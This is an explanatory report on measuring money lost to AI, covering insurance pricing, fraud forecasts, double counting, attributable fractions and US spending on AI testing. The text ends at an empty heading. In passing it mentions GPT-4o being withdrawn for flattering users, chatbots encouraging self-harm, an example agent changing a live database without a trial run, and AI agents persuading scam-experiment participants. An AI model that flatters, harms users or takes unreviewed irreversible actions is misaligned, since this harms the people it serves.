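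Robodebt shows how much an investigation can add to the documented loss. The first settlement, in 2021, was for A$112 million. A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, then released thousands of documents, many of which the victims' lawyers had never seen. These documents became the basis for a claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The second settlement brought the combined sum to as much as A$660.5 million, almost six times the original, even though the scheme had ended before either settlement. Biased hiring and lending systems rarely face such an inquiry.

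## Insurers' models and published forecasts

Insurers have to estimate losses before they happen, whereas courts and inquiries assess them afterwards, often years later. Insurers lose their own money if they set premiums too low, so they have a stronger reason than most publishers of loss figures to get the numbers right. However, they have few AI claims to learn from.

### How an insurer estimates expected loss

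Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, put a simple calculation at the heart of pricing insurance for AI agents:

Expected loss = probability of a costly failure per use × severity × amount of use

Severity is the average cost of one failure. A car insurer can estimate probability and severity from many thousands of past claims. It then adjusts the result for the customer's circumstances and adds a margin for profit.

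Suppose a retailer's chatbot handles 500,000 conversations a year, and each conversation that leads to a claim costs $20,000. The table shows how the expected annual loss changes with the probability that a conversation leads to a claim.

| Chance of a claim per conversation | Expected claims a year | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.5 | $10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5 | $100,000 |
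| 1 in 10,000 | 50 | $1 million |

An insurer with claims from hundreds of similar retailers could tell which row of the table is about right. Without those claims, it could test the chatbot, but measuring rare failures takes many tests. If 10,000 test conversations produce no failure, the insurer can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, the retailer would expect 150 claims a year, costing $3 million, so the test can't distinguish between any of the rows. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 conversations without a failure. Software could run that many, but simulated customers may not behave like real ones.

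The amount of use matters just as much. Trout and colleagues report that an index of AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while an index of use grew by about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80%, but the number of incidents roughly quadrupled, and total losses would have too if the average cost had stayed the same. The analysis comes from the lead author's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which works in AI insurance. Trout and colleagues consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions.

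### What insurers use instead of past claims

Trout and colleagues recommend two kinds of test. Performance evaluations measure how often a system fails at the work it will do, which gives a rough probability of failure. In red teaming, testers attack the system to find out how much damage it could do, which helps set an upper limit on severity. Both tests examine the current system, whereas old claims may involve a model the company has since replaced. Insurers can also estimate costs from similar failures that didn't involve AI. For example, compensation for a human adviser's bad financial advice is a reasonable starting point for estimating the cost of a chatbot's bad advice.

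Expert judgement can work well when there is little data. Insurers of early nuclear power stations estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). A government report from the same period put it at once in 20,000. According to Trout and colleagues, a later study found that only the insurers' estimate was of the right order of magnitude. The insurers employed engineers who inspected the plants, which probably helped. Still, the two estimates differed by a factor of 50, and nobody could have been sure at the time which one to trust.

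The 2026 paper *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* uses scenarios to estimate the dollar cost of failures by AI agents because "systematic agent-insurance claim histories do not yet exist". To check that the amounts were plausible, it collected 31 public loss events, ranging from the $812 Air Canada case to a cyberattack on the American company Change Healthcare with a projected cost of $2.3 billion. Many of the events were ordinary cyberattacks or software faults that did not involve AI. The collection gives a sense of how much digital failures can cost, but it can't be used to estimate how often AI agents will cause them.

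In one of the paper's examples, an agent repairs a program that reads dates and then changes a live database without a trial run. The method scores each of the agent's ten actions, giving most weight to actions that are hard to reverse, and converts the combined score into a 22.1% chance of a loss. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453. The premium is $12,324, nearly twice the expected loss, mainly because it includes an extra charge for unusually bad outcomes.

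The 22.1% probability comes from a default formula for turning scores into probabilities, not from a count of agents that damaged databases. If the true chance were a tenth of that, the expected loss would be about $645. Experts reviewed 300 of the paper's labels for other agent tasks and accepted 295 unchanged. This supports the way the method sorts risks, but not the size of its loss estimates. The paper presents the results as a way to compare insurance policies and controls, not as final prices.

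For *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent carry out 68,058 office tasks, such as cleaning up files and drafting emails, in an isolated test environment. Software checked the results, and a set of rules converted the failures into financial losses for 300 simulated companies. When the companies could buy insurance, 84% of them were using AI at the end of the simulation, compared with 75% when they could not, and fewer went bankrupt. The agent's mistakes were real, but the companies were simulated and the rules determined the dollar amounts, so these losses don't belong in a total of what AI has cost.

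### When one failure hits thousands of companies

Insurance works best when customers' losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, and each has a 1% chance of losing $100,000 to an AI failure in a given year. The insurer expects to pay $10 million a year. If the failures are independent, its payouts will fall between about $8 million and $12 million in 95% of years, so it can collect a little more than $12 million in premiums and rarely run short.

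Now suppose all 10,000 companies use the same AI model, which fails one year in 100, and each failure costs every company $100,000. The expected loss is still $10 million a year. But the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. In that year, its $12 million in premiums would fall $988 million short of the claims.

Adding customers does not solve this problem. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* proves that, as the number of customers grows, the variance of the average claim approaches

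q(1 − q)(m₁ − m₀)²

where q is the probability of a shared failure, m₁ is the average claim when it happens and m₀ is the average claim when it does not. In the example, q is 0.01, m₁ is $100,000 and m₀ is zero. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is about $10,000 per company, ten times the expected loss of $1,000. It would be the same with a million customers.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. In 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o more agreeable, then withdrew it about a week later because many users found the model too flattering. If a similar change caused financial losses, it could affect thousands of companies at once.

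Some features of the market reduce the danger. Most developers of AI applications keep a backup model from another supplier, and each supplier offers several models that fail in different ways. Researchers have also found and fixed many flaws before anyone exploited them widely. These protections help most when a model stops working, because customers notice and can switch. They seem less useful when a model keeps running but gives plausible wrong answers.

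Past claims are a poor guide to this kind of loss. If a shared failure happens one year in 100, ten years of claims have a 90% chance of including none, so an insurer with a decade of low losses could still be charging far too little.

### Exclusions, special policies and claims

As of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in older policies that were written without mentioning AI and priced without accounting for it, according to Trout and colleagues. Insurers call this unintended cover "silent". If a company claims for a deepfake fraud under its crime policy, for instance, the insurer may record the payment only as a crime claim.

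Insurers have started to exclude AI from these policies. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability insurance. WR Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed their own exclusions, and American regulators have approved more than 80% of such filings. The exclusions may be difficult to enforce because, as EconoFact points out, it can be hard to prove that AI played a part in a cyberattack.

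A smaller group of insurers sells policies specifically for AI. Munich Re, a large German insurer, has covered companies since 2018 against models that become less accurate over time. Armilla, a specialist in AI cover, launched a liability policy through the Lloyd's insurance market in April 2025. Newer policies cover failures such as false answers and leaked data, with limits of up to $50 million. A policy with that limit could have covered twice the Arup loss, if it included fraud, but only about an eighth of Zillow's write-downs. The largest AI companies want much more cover. EconoFact cites a 2025 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had been unable to buy as much as its potential lawsuits might require.

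*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Leung and colleagues counted a threat as covered if an insurer's public material named it or used wording broad enough to include it. They warn that this measures what insurers advertise rather than what they would pay under the contract.

An exclusion shows that an insurer does not want to cover a risk under that policy at the current price. The insurer may expect large losses, be unable to estimate them, or worry about one model failing at thousands of customers. It may also hope to sell the cover separately, and Munich Re's head of AI insurance has predicted that exclusions will create "repurchase demand". The spread of exclusions is therefore good evidence of uncertainty but weak evidence of high losses. It also makes future losses harder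 to track, because a company whose policy excludes AI has no reason to file a claim.

Insurers may have paid for AI losses in 2025 and 2026 despite the lack of systematic claim histories. They usually keep claims data private, and under silent cover even their own records don't show AI's part in a loss. Trout and colleagues report that American consumers filed about 800 lawsuits over AI in 2025, up 140% from 2024. Separately, the solar company Wolf River Electric sued Google over false statements by Google's AI search feature, which allegedly cost the company contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. But a lawsuit can fail or settle for far less than the amount sought, and insurance may not cover the result, so these figures don't measure paid claims.

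### Deloitte's forecast of $40 billion

Public forecasts give much larger figures, but their publishers do not have to pay if the forecasts are wrong. In May 2024 Deloitte, an accounting and consulting firm, predicted that generative AI could help push American losses to fraud against banks and their customers from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion in 2027. Deloitte gives the growth rate as 32% a year, but that would produce $37.3 billion, and reaching $40 billion would take about 34%.

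The $40 billion is also the highest of three scenarios. The Daily Hodl (2024) reports a base case of $30 billion, and Biometric Update's *Deloitte predicts losses of up to $40B from generative AI-powered fraud* gives a conservative prediction of about $22 billion. Deloitte produced the scenarios by scoring each of the 26 fraud types in the FBI's complaint data for exposure to generative AI and assuming a growth rate for each. Its method note doesn't list the scores or the rates, so outsiders can't check them.

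The $12.3 billion starting point almost certainly includes fraud committed without AI. Deloitte built the forecast on the FBI's general fraud categories, and reported losses in complaints mentioning AI were only $893 million two years later. The $40 billion is therefore best read as a forecast of all fraud, assuming criminals use generative AI. The part caused by AI would be the difference between that total and the total if they did not use it. If fraud would have grown by 10% a year anyway, it would have reached $18 billion by 2027, leaving $22 billion for AI. The 10% is invented for illustration, and Deloitte does not publish a comparable figure.

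At Deloitte's projected growth rate of 32%, losses would have reached $21.4 billion in 2025. The FBI's total for all online crime that year was $20.9 billion, so the forecast looks quite accurate if it refers to fraud in general. If it refers only to AI fraud, it was 24 times the losses reported in complaints that mentioned AI. Victims sometimes don't notice that AI was used, but unnoticed AI use would have to account for nearly all AI fraud losses to explain the difference.

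The match with the overall total is also weak evidence that Deloitte was right about AI. Deloitte estimated that generative AI email fraud could cost $11.5 billion by 2027 in its most aggressive scenario. The FBI's figures for 2025 imply losses of about $3 billion from all business email fraud, up only slightly from $2.7 billion in 2022. Even if AI played a part in every case, those losses would have to almost quadruple in two years to reach the forecast.

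A later forecast from the same Deloitte research centre is more modest, though it covers a narrower set of crimes. It uses FTC data on scams in which victims authorise the payment. Deloitte expects these losses to rise from $8.3 billion in 2024 to $14.9 billion in 2028, or to $18.2 billion if AI fraud outpaces defences. That is annual growth of 16% or 22%. Again, the figures include scams that don't involve AI.

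Other publishers have repeated the $40 billion but changed its meaning. Quartz described it as American "banking losses from fraud", although the FBI data also include losses by consumers and businesses. TaskUs, which sells fraud prevention, called it deepfake fraud in *Unmasking Deepfake Fraud*. AI CERTs also applied that label to the starting point, listing $12.3 billion as "lost to Deepfake Fraud in 2023". ScamVerify, a scam-checking service, presented the $40 billion as a worldwide forecast from Juniper Research and Experian. A mix-up seems more likely than a separate forecast that happens to reach the same total in the same year.

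### The $67.4 billion hallucination figure

Many websites claim that AI hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact, cost businesses $67.4 billion worldwide in 2024. The figure dates back to at least May 24, 2025, when Spivack (2025), in *The Hidden Cost Crisis*, attributed it to "recent comprehensive studies" and credited AllAboutAI, a website about AI. Deloitte published an outline of its method, but no method, sample or list of losses has come to light for the $67.4 billion figure, so readers can't tell what it includes or whether anyone measured it.

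Later pages credited the figure to different sources, so a reader might think that several researchers had reached the same result. The pages probably all repeat one number. Four Dots listed it in a table, crediting AllAboutAI. Parekh's *$67.4 Billion in Losses Shows the Cost of Trusting AI Without Oversight* then credited "research compiled by FourDots". Roaming Pigs' *AI Hallucinations in the Enterprise* attributed the same number to "Nova Spivack's research". By June 2026, FDM Group's *Is your AI lying to you?* (2026) introduced it with "Research shows".

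ViviScape also projected losses of $112 billion for 2025. It applied a growth rate of 66% to a figure it had not explained, so the projection has no clear basis either, despite its apparent precision.

Almost any total could result, depending on what counts as a loss. ViviScape also estimates that checking AI output costs $14,200 per employee each year. At that rate, checking by 4.7 million employees would cost $67.4 billion a year, even if they caught every mistake. That would be a cost of preventing losses rather than a loss from wrong answers. Infosys put the worldwide cost of AI incidents to businesses at no more than $2.9 billion a year. The $67.4 billion figure for hallucinations is 23 times as large, although hallucinations are only one kind of AI failure.

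## Whether the figures can be added up

Adding up the figures from surveys, complaints, databases and case records would not give a sound annual total, because some losses appear in several of these sources and many appear in none.

### Where the sources overlap

Suppose criminals use a cloned voice to steal $2 million from a manufacturer. The company reports the theft to the FBI, its finance chief includes the loss in a consultancy's survey, and an incident database later adds a local newspaper article that gives the sum. Anyone who adds the three sources together will count the same loss three times, for a total of $6 million.

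| Sources | AI losses that both may include | AI losses that both tend to miss |
|---|---|---|
| FBI complaints and company surveys | Fraud against large companies | System failures at small companies |
| FBI and FTC complaints | Scams against consumers | Losses of victims who tell nobody |
| Company surveys and court records | Fines and settlements | Harm to customers who never sue |
| FBI complaints and incident databases | Scams that reach the news | Scams in which nobody notices the AI |
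| AI Incident Database and OECD monitor | Prominent cases in the English-language press | Failures that companies keep to themselves |

The first overlap is probably small. Business email compromise, the fraud aimed most directly at companies, accounted for only $30 million of the FBI's AI figure. Even if EY's $4.3 billion included all of that, the overlap would be less than 1% of EY's total.

The two American complaint systems overlap much more. The FBI recorded $8.6 billion in losses from investment scams of all kinds in 2025, and AARP, an American organisation for older people, gives the FTC's figure as $7.9 billion. The FTC's database includes complaints from the FBI, so the combined loss could be anywhere from $8.6 billion to $16.5 billion.

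A single entry in a news database can also include another source's entire total. OECD's *AI-Driven Impersonation Scams Cause Record Crypto Losses in 2025* (2026), one entry in its incident monitor, attributes $14 billion in losses to scammers who used AI tools. The sum comes from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. The company's head of cyber threat intelligence told a Senate committee that $14 billion was the minimum for all cryptocurrency scams worldwide, with or without AI (Burns Koven, 2026, *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*). Some of the victims presumably also complained to the FBI.

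A single database can also contain duplicates. The OECD's software groups articles about the same event only if they appear within four days of each other, so later coverage can create a second entry. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's monitor for cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm, they found 77 matching entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained.

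### Losses that nobody counts

Small companies are largely missing from the figures. EY, Infosys and WitnessAI surveyed only large companies. A small shop can report a fraud to the police, but no source records the loss if its own AI system sets the wrong prices.

Most countries are missing from the figures as well. Infosys covered seven countries and EY 21, while about 85% of the people who complained to the FBI in 2024 gave an American address. This gap may be growing. According to *Tracking the unseen* (2026), a report from the United Nations' crime research institute, UNICRI, generative AI helps criminals enter new countries cheaply by adapting their scams into impersonations that fit the local language and culture. Some of the losses AI adds may therefore fall in places where no agency records AI's part in fraud.

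People harmed by bias are the hardest to count. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass before it enters a public database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, keep a record and report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition. If half of the remaining cases passed each filter, a rate invented for illustration, fewer than 2% would reach the database. Their example is a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country. No victim can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone identifying the pattern.

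Adding the figures together would count some losses more than once and miss others, and these errors can't be assumed to cancel out. Counting a loss three times at most triples the amount it adds to the total, but nobody knows how large the uncounted losses are.

### How much of a loss AI caused

Even a perfect count of AI-related losses would overstate what AI caused. The attributable fraction corrects for this:

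Attributable fraction = (loss with AI − loss without AI) ÷ loss with AI

The fraction of losses caused by AI is zero if the frauds would have taken the same amount without it. If AI multiplies the number of successful frauds by *f* and their average size by *s*, the fraction is 1 − 1/(*f* × *s*).

The table applies three fractions to an invented $100 million of AI-related fraud.

| Attributable fraction | AI-caused loss | Loss without AI | How much AI multiplied the loss |
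|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 million | $90 million | 1.1 times |
| 50% | $50 million | $50 million | 2 times |
| 90% | $90 million | $10 million | 10 times |

Two recent studies offer some evidence on the attributable fraction for scams. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) examines scams in which criminals build a friendship or romance by text before suggesting a fake investment. In its experiment, 22 people exchanged messages for a week with one human and one AI agent, believing both were human. They complied with 46% of the AI's requests and 18% of the human's. If real scams followed the same pattern and each success brought in the same amount, the attributable fraction would be about 61%.

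The experiment supports only limited conclusions, because its 22 participants lost no money and it tested only the early, trust-building stage of a scam. Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam operations, and learned that senior staff take over when it is time to extract the money. In one operation of about 300 people, 87% of the staff did the earlier work, which AI could largely automate. Automating it would lower the criminals' wage bill, but victims would lose more only if the criminals used the savings to reach more people or became more persuasive.

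The second piece of evidence comes from payments to actual scams. Burns Koven reported that scams with visible payments to Chinese sellers of AI tools took in $3.2 million on average, compared with $719,000 for other scams. If AI caused the whole difference, the attributable fraction would be 78%. The scams linked to these sellers also received about nine times as many payments a day and had about nine times the median daily revenue, so the extra money seems to have come mainly from more payments, not larger ones.

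However, the same testimony reports that scams using phishing kits (ready-made fake websites and messages) were 688 times as effective in dollar terms as regular scams, and that those buying social media accounts in bulk were 238 times as effective. If these tools also caused the differences, and their effects multiplied, a scam using both would take in more than 160,000 times as much as one using neither, which is hard to believe. More likely, large, well-organised gangs buy more tools of every kind. The 78% is therefore probably too high, although some of the "other" scams may have bought AI tools through ordinary payment channels, which would bias the figure downwards.

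Deployment failures need the same correction. If an airline's chatbot gives wrong answers that cost $1 million a year, but the staff it replaced made mistakes that cost $1.2 million a year, the chatbot has reduced the airline's losses by $200,000 a year. A survey would still record a $1 million loss from AI.

### How researchers handled the cost of cybercrime

In 2011 a report for the British government by Detica, part of the defence company BAE, estimated that cybercrime cost the UK £27 billion a year. Of this, £21 billion was losses to companies, supposedly from espionage and stolen ideas. Many experts did not believe the estimate, and the Ministry of Defence asked for a better account, which Anderson, Barton and colleagues published in 2012 as *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*.

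"Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime" separates four amounts: criminal revenue, direct losses to victims (including time spent repairing the damage), indirect losses to society (such as those caused when people avoid online banking), and defence costs. The cost to society is the sum of the last three. Adding criminal revenue would count the stolen money twice, since it is already part of the victims' direct losses.

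For new crimes that depend on the internet, such as fake antivirus software, Anderson and colleagues found that indirect and defence costs were at least ten times what the criminals earned. The network of hijacked computers behind a third of the spam sent in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion preventing spam. Among older crimes, defence costs were roughly equal to the losses for payment card fraud and much smaller than the losses for tax and welfare fraud.

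The 2019 follow-up, *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, reached much the same result. New computer crimes cost the typical citizen tens of cents a year, while defending against the networks that support online crime cost tens of dollars. Both studies recommended spending less on anticipating cybercrime and more on responding to it, particularly on catching the criminals.

Anderson and colleagues refused to publish a grand total. Their British figures for new cybercrimes add up to about $170 million, but online card fraud alone cost $210 million and tax fraud $12 billion. A grand total would therefore depend almost entirely on whether tax fraud counts as cybercrime now that people file their taxes online. The 2019 study covered 22 crimes and also gave no single figure, according to the cyber insurer Coalition.

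The same caution applies to losses from AI, especially to defence costs. Companies in the Infosys survey spent about three times as much on responsible AI as they lost to incidents. Adding that spending to the losses would make AI look more harmful whenever companies spent more on precautions.

### A range for 2025

It is still possible to build a rough range for losses that AI caused worldwide in 2025, as long as the assumptions are visible. The calculation here covers fraud and companies' own AI failures, and leaves out defence costs. For fraud it borrows the method that Lukosiute and colleagues used to scale FBI figures up to the world:

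AI-caused fraud = reported US losses ÷ share of losses reported × 3.8 × attributable fraction

The multiplier of 3.8 is the size of the world economy relative to the American one. Dividing the $893 million in reported losses by a reporting share of 30%, then multiplying by an attributable fraction of 50% and by 3.8, gives $5.7 billion. Infosys's worldwide estimate of losses from AI failures at companies has a midpoint of $2.15 billion a year, and half of that adds $1.1 billion. The middle estimate is therefore about $6.7 billion.

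The table shows how the total changes when one assumption moves and the others stay at their middle values.

| Assumption | Middle value | Values tested | Resulting total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported US fraud losses involving AI | $893 million | $625 million to $7.5 billion | $5.0 billion to $48.8 billion |
| Share of fraud losses reported | 30% | 90% to 10% | $3.0 billion to $18.0 billion |
| Attributable fraction | 50% | 10% to 90% | $1.3 billion to $12.1 billion |
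| Company losses from AI failures, worldwide | $2.15 billion | $1.4 billion to $32 billion | $6.4 billion to $21.6 billion |

The best available range is therefore roughly $1 billion to $50 billion. The middle values and several of the limits are judgements, so the range is not a statistical confidence interval.

The total depends most on the first assumption, which is how much reported fraud involved AI. The low value is based on the assumption that 30% of the losses in the FBI's AI figure came from complaints that mentioned AI wrongly. For the high value, Mengesha and colleagues note that $7.28 billion of the investment fraud reported in 2025 was a type of cryptocurrency scam that the FBI associates with AI-generated media. Counting all of it as AI-related and adding the AI-labelled losses from other crimes gives $7.5 billion, which is surely too high, though nobody knows by how much.

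Lukosiute and colleagues used reporting rates from 10% to 90%, though they considered 90% extreme. The middle rate, 30%, is three times the lowest and a third of the highest. The high value for company failures is based on worldwide losses of 11 times Infosys's upper estimate, because EY's average loss per company was 11 times Infosys's. EY's sample can't support a worldwide estimate, so this only tests how much the choice of survey matters. The high value could also count some fraud twice, since EY did not exclude fraud from its definition of a loss.

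Moving every assumption in the same direction would give a range from $0.4 billion to $287 billion. The top figure is not credible, because its fraud component alone would be $258 billion, almost two thirds of the $400 billion that Lukosiute and colleagues estimate for the direct and response costs of all cybercrime.

The range includes nothing from the documented cases, because most of those losses date from before 2025 and the Tesla award from that year was mostly punitive damages. It also excludes losses from bias, which could be large, because no source gives a worldwide figure for them. Scaling by the size of the economy is crude, since some countries attract more fraud relative to their wealth than others do. It also counts some foreign losses twice, because the FBI's figures already include complaints from abroad.

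### How far to trust each kind of source

The grades below are judgements about how well each kind of source measures money lost to AI. "Coverage" is how much of the loss the source could capture, "checking" is whether anyone verifies the amounts, "definition" is how clearly the source separates AI losses from others, and "independence" is whether the publisher has no stake in the result.

| Kind of source | Coverage | Checking | Definition | Independence |
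|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company surveys | Fair | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Crime complaints | Fair | Fair | Fair | Good |
| Incident databases | Poor | Fair | Fair | Good |
| Court and company records | Poor | Good | Fair | Good |
| Insurers' and forecasters' models | Good | Poor | Poor | Fair |

Court and company records have the best-checked sums but cover very few losses. Loss models can cover all losses, but only because their builders fill the gaps with assumptions. Crime complaints are the best compromise, so the range starts from them. FBI analysts adjust the reported sums and the bureau has no commercial interest in them, but nobody confirms that AI was involved. Incident databases get a poor grade for coverage because so few of their thousands of entries include a sum. The grade for loss models is an average, because an insurer that loses money when its estimates are wrong deserves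 more trust than a company selling fraud software.

### The case for a rough total

Lukosiute and colleagues argue that even an order-of-magnitude estimate helps decision-makers. They reviewed 27 estimates of cybercrime damage, in a field where published totals ran from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars. Whether the total is nearer $10 billion or $1 trillion affects how much a government should spend on the problem. If no better estimate is available, officials may well use a careless one, such as the $67.4 billion figure for hallucinations.

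Lukosiute and colleagues discuss two thresholds for serious harm from AI-enabled cybercrime, $1 billion and $100 billion, which some AI companies and lawmakers have used. Based on the range for 2025, AI-caused losses that year were probably between the two. But the range is far too wide to show whether losses rose by half from one year to the next.

High totals can also be dismissed too easily. An article from NIST, the American standards agency, criticises estimates that assume cybercrime cannot cost more than car crashes or petty theft. Unlike a burglar, who has to be physically present, an online criminal can reach victims anywhere. The objection is fair, and AI strengthens it by making each additional victim cheaper to reach. It applies less to the check on the $287 billion figure, because that check compares one part of cybercrime with the whole.

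An accurate total has to measure losses that happened. In 2018 the research organisation RAND published three models of cyber risk that gave worldwide costs of $799 billion, $10.1 trillion and $22.5 trillion. Lukosiute and colleagues point out that the first two left out the probability of an attack, and that the second counted assets, including cornfields, whether or not a cyberattack could affect them. People often cite these models as estimates of actual losses, although they describe possible losses.

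Anyone publishing a total should also limit it to a single year, keep defence costs separate and state the attributable fraction, even if that is a guess. They should give a range, show the calculation so that others can change the assumptions, and list missing losses as unknown instead of counting them as zero. *Net Losses*, an earlier estimate of the worldwide cost of cybercrime, drew on incomplete data and urged governments to collect and publish better figures.

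To track change over time, Lukosiute and colleagues suggest watching more specific signs, such as AI-written code in malware or changes in the number of people scam operations employ. A panel of experts could then judge how much AI had increased each type of crime, which would give later estimates a better basis for the attributable fraction than the 50% used here.

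## What is spent on AI capability and on AI safety research

Spending on AI is better documented than losses from AI, because listed companies publish audited accounts and governments publish budgets. The best records are for data centres, which receive the largest sums. Spending on safety research is much less well documented, especially for research that AI companies do themselves.

### Three measures of capability spending

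Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital investments in 2025, according to the technology site Tom's Hardware. An October 2026 Fortune article on AI capital spending puts their planned spending for 2026 at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. If all four reach those figures, they will spend about $740 billion.

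Capital spending is money spent on things that last longer than a year, such as land, buildings, servers and chips. The four companies' figures include some spending that has little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses and the computers behind ordinary websites. But they leave out running costs like researchers' salaries, electricity and fees for training data. They also leave out spending by all other companies, including every Chinese one.

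A second measure is the money investors put into private AI companies. *Innovation Lightbulb*, a short analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, puts private investment in American AI at more than $109 billion in 2024. Stanford's AI Index has the same figure for that year. Investment differs somewhat from spending, because a company may still have most of the money a year after raising it. The measure also leaves out what companies such as Google and Meta spend on AI from their own profits.

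The broadest measure is a forecast of customers' total spending on AI worldwide. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) cites a projected rise from $1.75 trillion in 2025 to $2.52 trillion in 2026. These figures match a forecast by the research firm Gartner, which covers servers, software and services. The total is a poor measure of spending on AI capability because it includes purchases by customers who use AI without making it more powerful, such as a hospital that buys a program for typing up doctors' notes.

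### How the same dollar gets counted three times

These measures overlap, so adding them up would greatly overstate the total. Suppose investors buy $10 billion of new shares in an AI laboratory. The laboratory pays $2 billion to its staff and $8 billion to a cloud company for computing power. The cloud company spends $6 billion on servers, and the other $2 billion covers electricity, other costs and profit.

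Statistics on private investment would record $10 billion, and those on capital spending $6 billion. A market total could also include the laboratory's $8 billion cloud bill. The three amounts add up to $24 billion, but the investors put in only $10 billion.

The cloud company usually buys the servers and earns the money back in rent over several years. The same server can then appear in the cloud company's capital spending for 2025 and, as part of the rent, in the laboratory's costs for 2027. Limiting the sum to a single year therefore removes only some of the double counting.

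Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, which buys computing power from Amazon. Some of that investment can therefore return to Amazon as revenue and help pay for more servers, which count as capital spending. Microsoft and OpenAI have had a similar arrangement.

It is safest to measure the money at only one stage. For 2025 the best choice is probably the $410 billion of capital spending, because it comes from company accounts and has already been spent. It should carry a label such as "capital spending by four large companies", since it leaves out some AI spending and includes some spending on other things.

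Governments also buy AI, and the potential value of their contracts can far exceed the money committed. Denford and colleagues found 1,743 new American federal contracts that mentioned "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their descriptions and had effective dates from September 2023 to March 2026. Agencies had committed $7.2 billion under these contracts, which had a potential value of $91.8 billion.

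The potential value is what the government would pay if it used every option in every contract. For example, an agency might sign a five-year agreement for up to $50 million of software but order only $4 million in the first year. The $7.2 billion is a better measure of money committed, and it averages roughly $2.9 billion a year over about two and a half years. The Defense Department accounted for 98.9% of the potential value. Most of this money is presumably for buying AI products, and a search for two terms can't show how much of it went toward making them safe.

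### What the United States spends on testing AI

CAISI, the American government's AI testing body, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For fiscal 2026, the year to September 2026, Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement. Federal Budget IQ, a budget news service, quotes the funding agreement as giving CAISI "up to $10,000,000". *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), which a group of House members sent to the appropriations committee in April, describes the same $10 million as "allocated". Under the "up to" wording, NIST could spend less.

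The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants a larger CAISI, estimates that the centre had about $15 million for the year. This estimate includes half of a $10 million loan, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances upgrades to federal government technology. The loan raises what CAISI could spend in 2026 but not its regular budget.

The president asked for much more for fiscal 2027. The think tank puts the request at $27 million, an $11 million base plus a $16 million expansion. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), by NIST's budget director and policy director, gives an increase of $17 million, from $11 million to $28 million. Rounding may explain the difference, and NIST is the more direct source.

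Congress has not agreed to that increase. In May the House Appropriations Committee (2026) recommended up to $15 million for CAISI. NIST would have to use part of the money for grants on securing AI chips and verifying their location, so less than $15 million would remain for testing models.

Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House science committee unanimously approved a bill in June to make CAISI permanent and authorise $20 million a year for it from fiscal 2027 to 2032. CAISI would get none of that money until Congress passed an appropriation. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment. He conceded that nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI needed.

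| Figure for CAISI | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriation for fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million | Law |
| Money available in fiscal 2026 | About $15 million | Institute for Progress estimate, including half of a loan |
| President's request for fiscal 2027 | $28 million, or $27 million according to the Institute for Progress | Request |
| House appropriations bill for fiscal 2027 | Up to $15 million | Committee recommendation |
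| House science bill, fiscal 2027 to 2032 | $20 million a year | Authorisation approved in committee |
| Obernolte's amendment | $100 million a year | Withdrawn |
| Budget to carry out all of CAISI's tasks | $84 million a year | Institute for Progress estimate |

The Senate has its own version of the spending bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $81.06 billion in regular funding for all the agencies it covers and supports AI research at NIST in general terms. The two chambers have yet to agree on final funding levels, and temporary funding expires on December 11, 2026, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Temporary funding usually keeps agencies near the previous year's level, so CAISI probably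 started fiscal 2027 with a regular budget of around $10 million a year.

The overall budget of NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, is a bad guide to spending on AI safety research. It rose from $1.16 billion in fiscal 2025 to $1.85 billion in 2026, but Gates and Szakal show that $663 million of the 2026 total went to projects chosen by members of Congress. Funding for NIST's laboratory programmes fell from $857 million to $844 million, and would drop to $725 million under the House bill.

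### Testing and research

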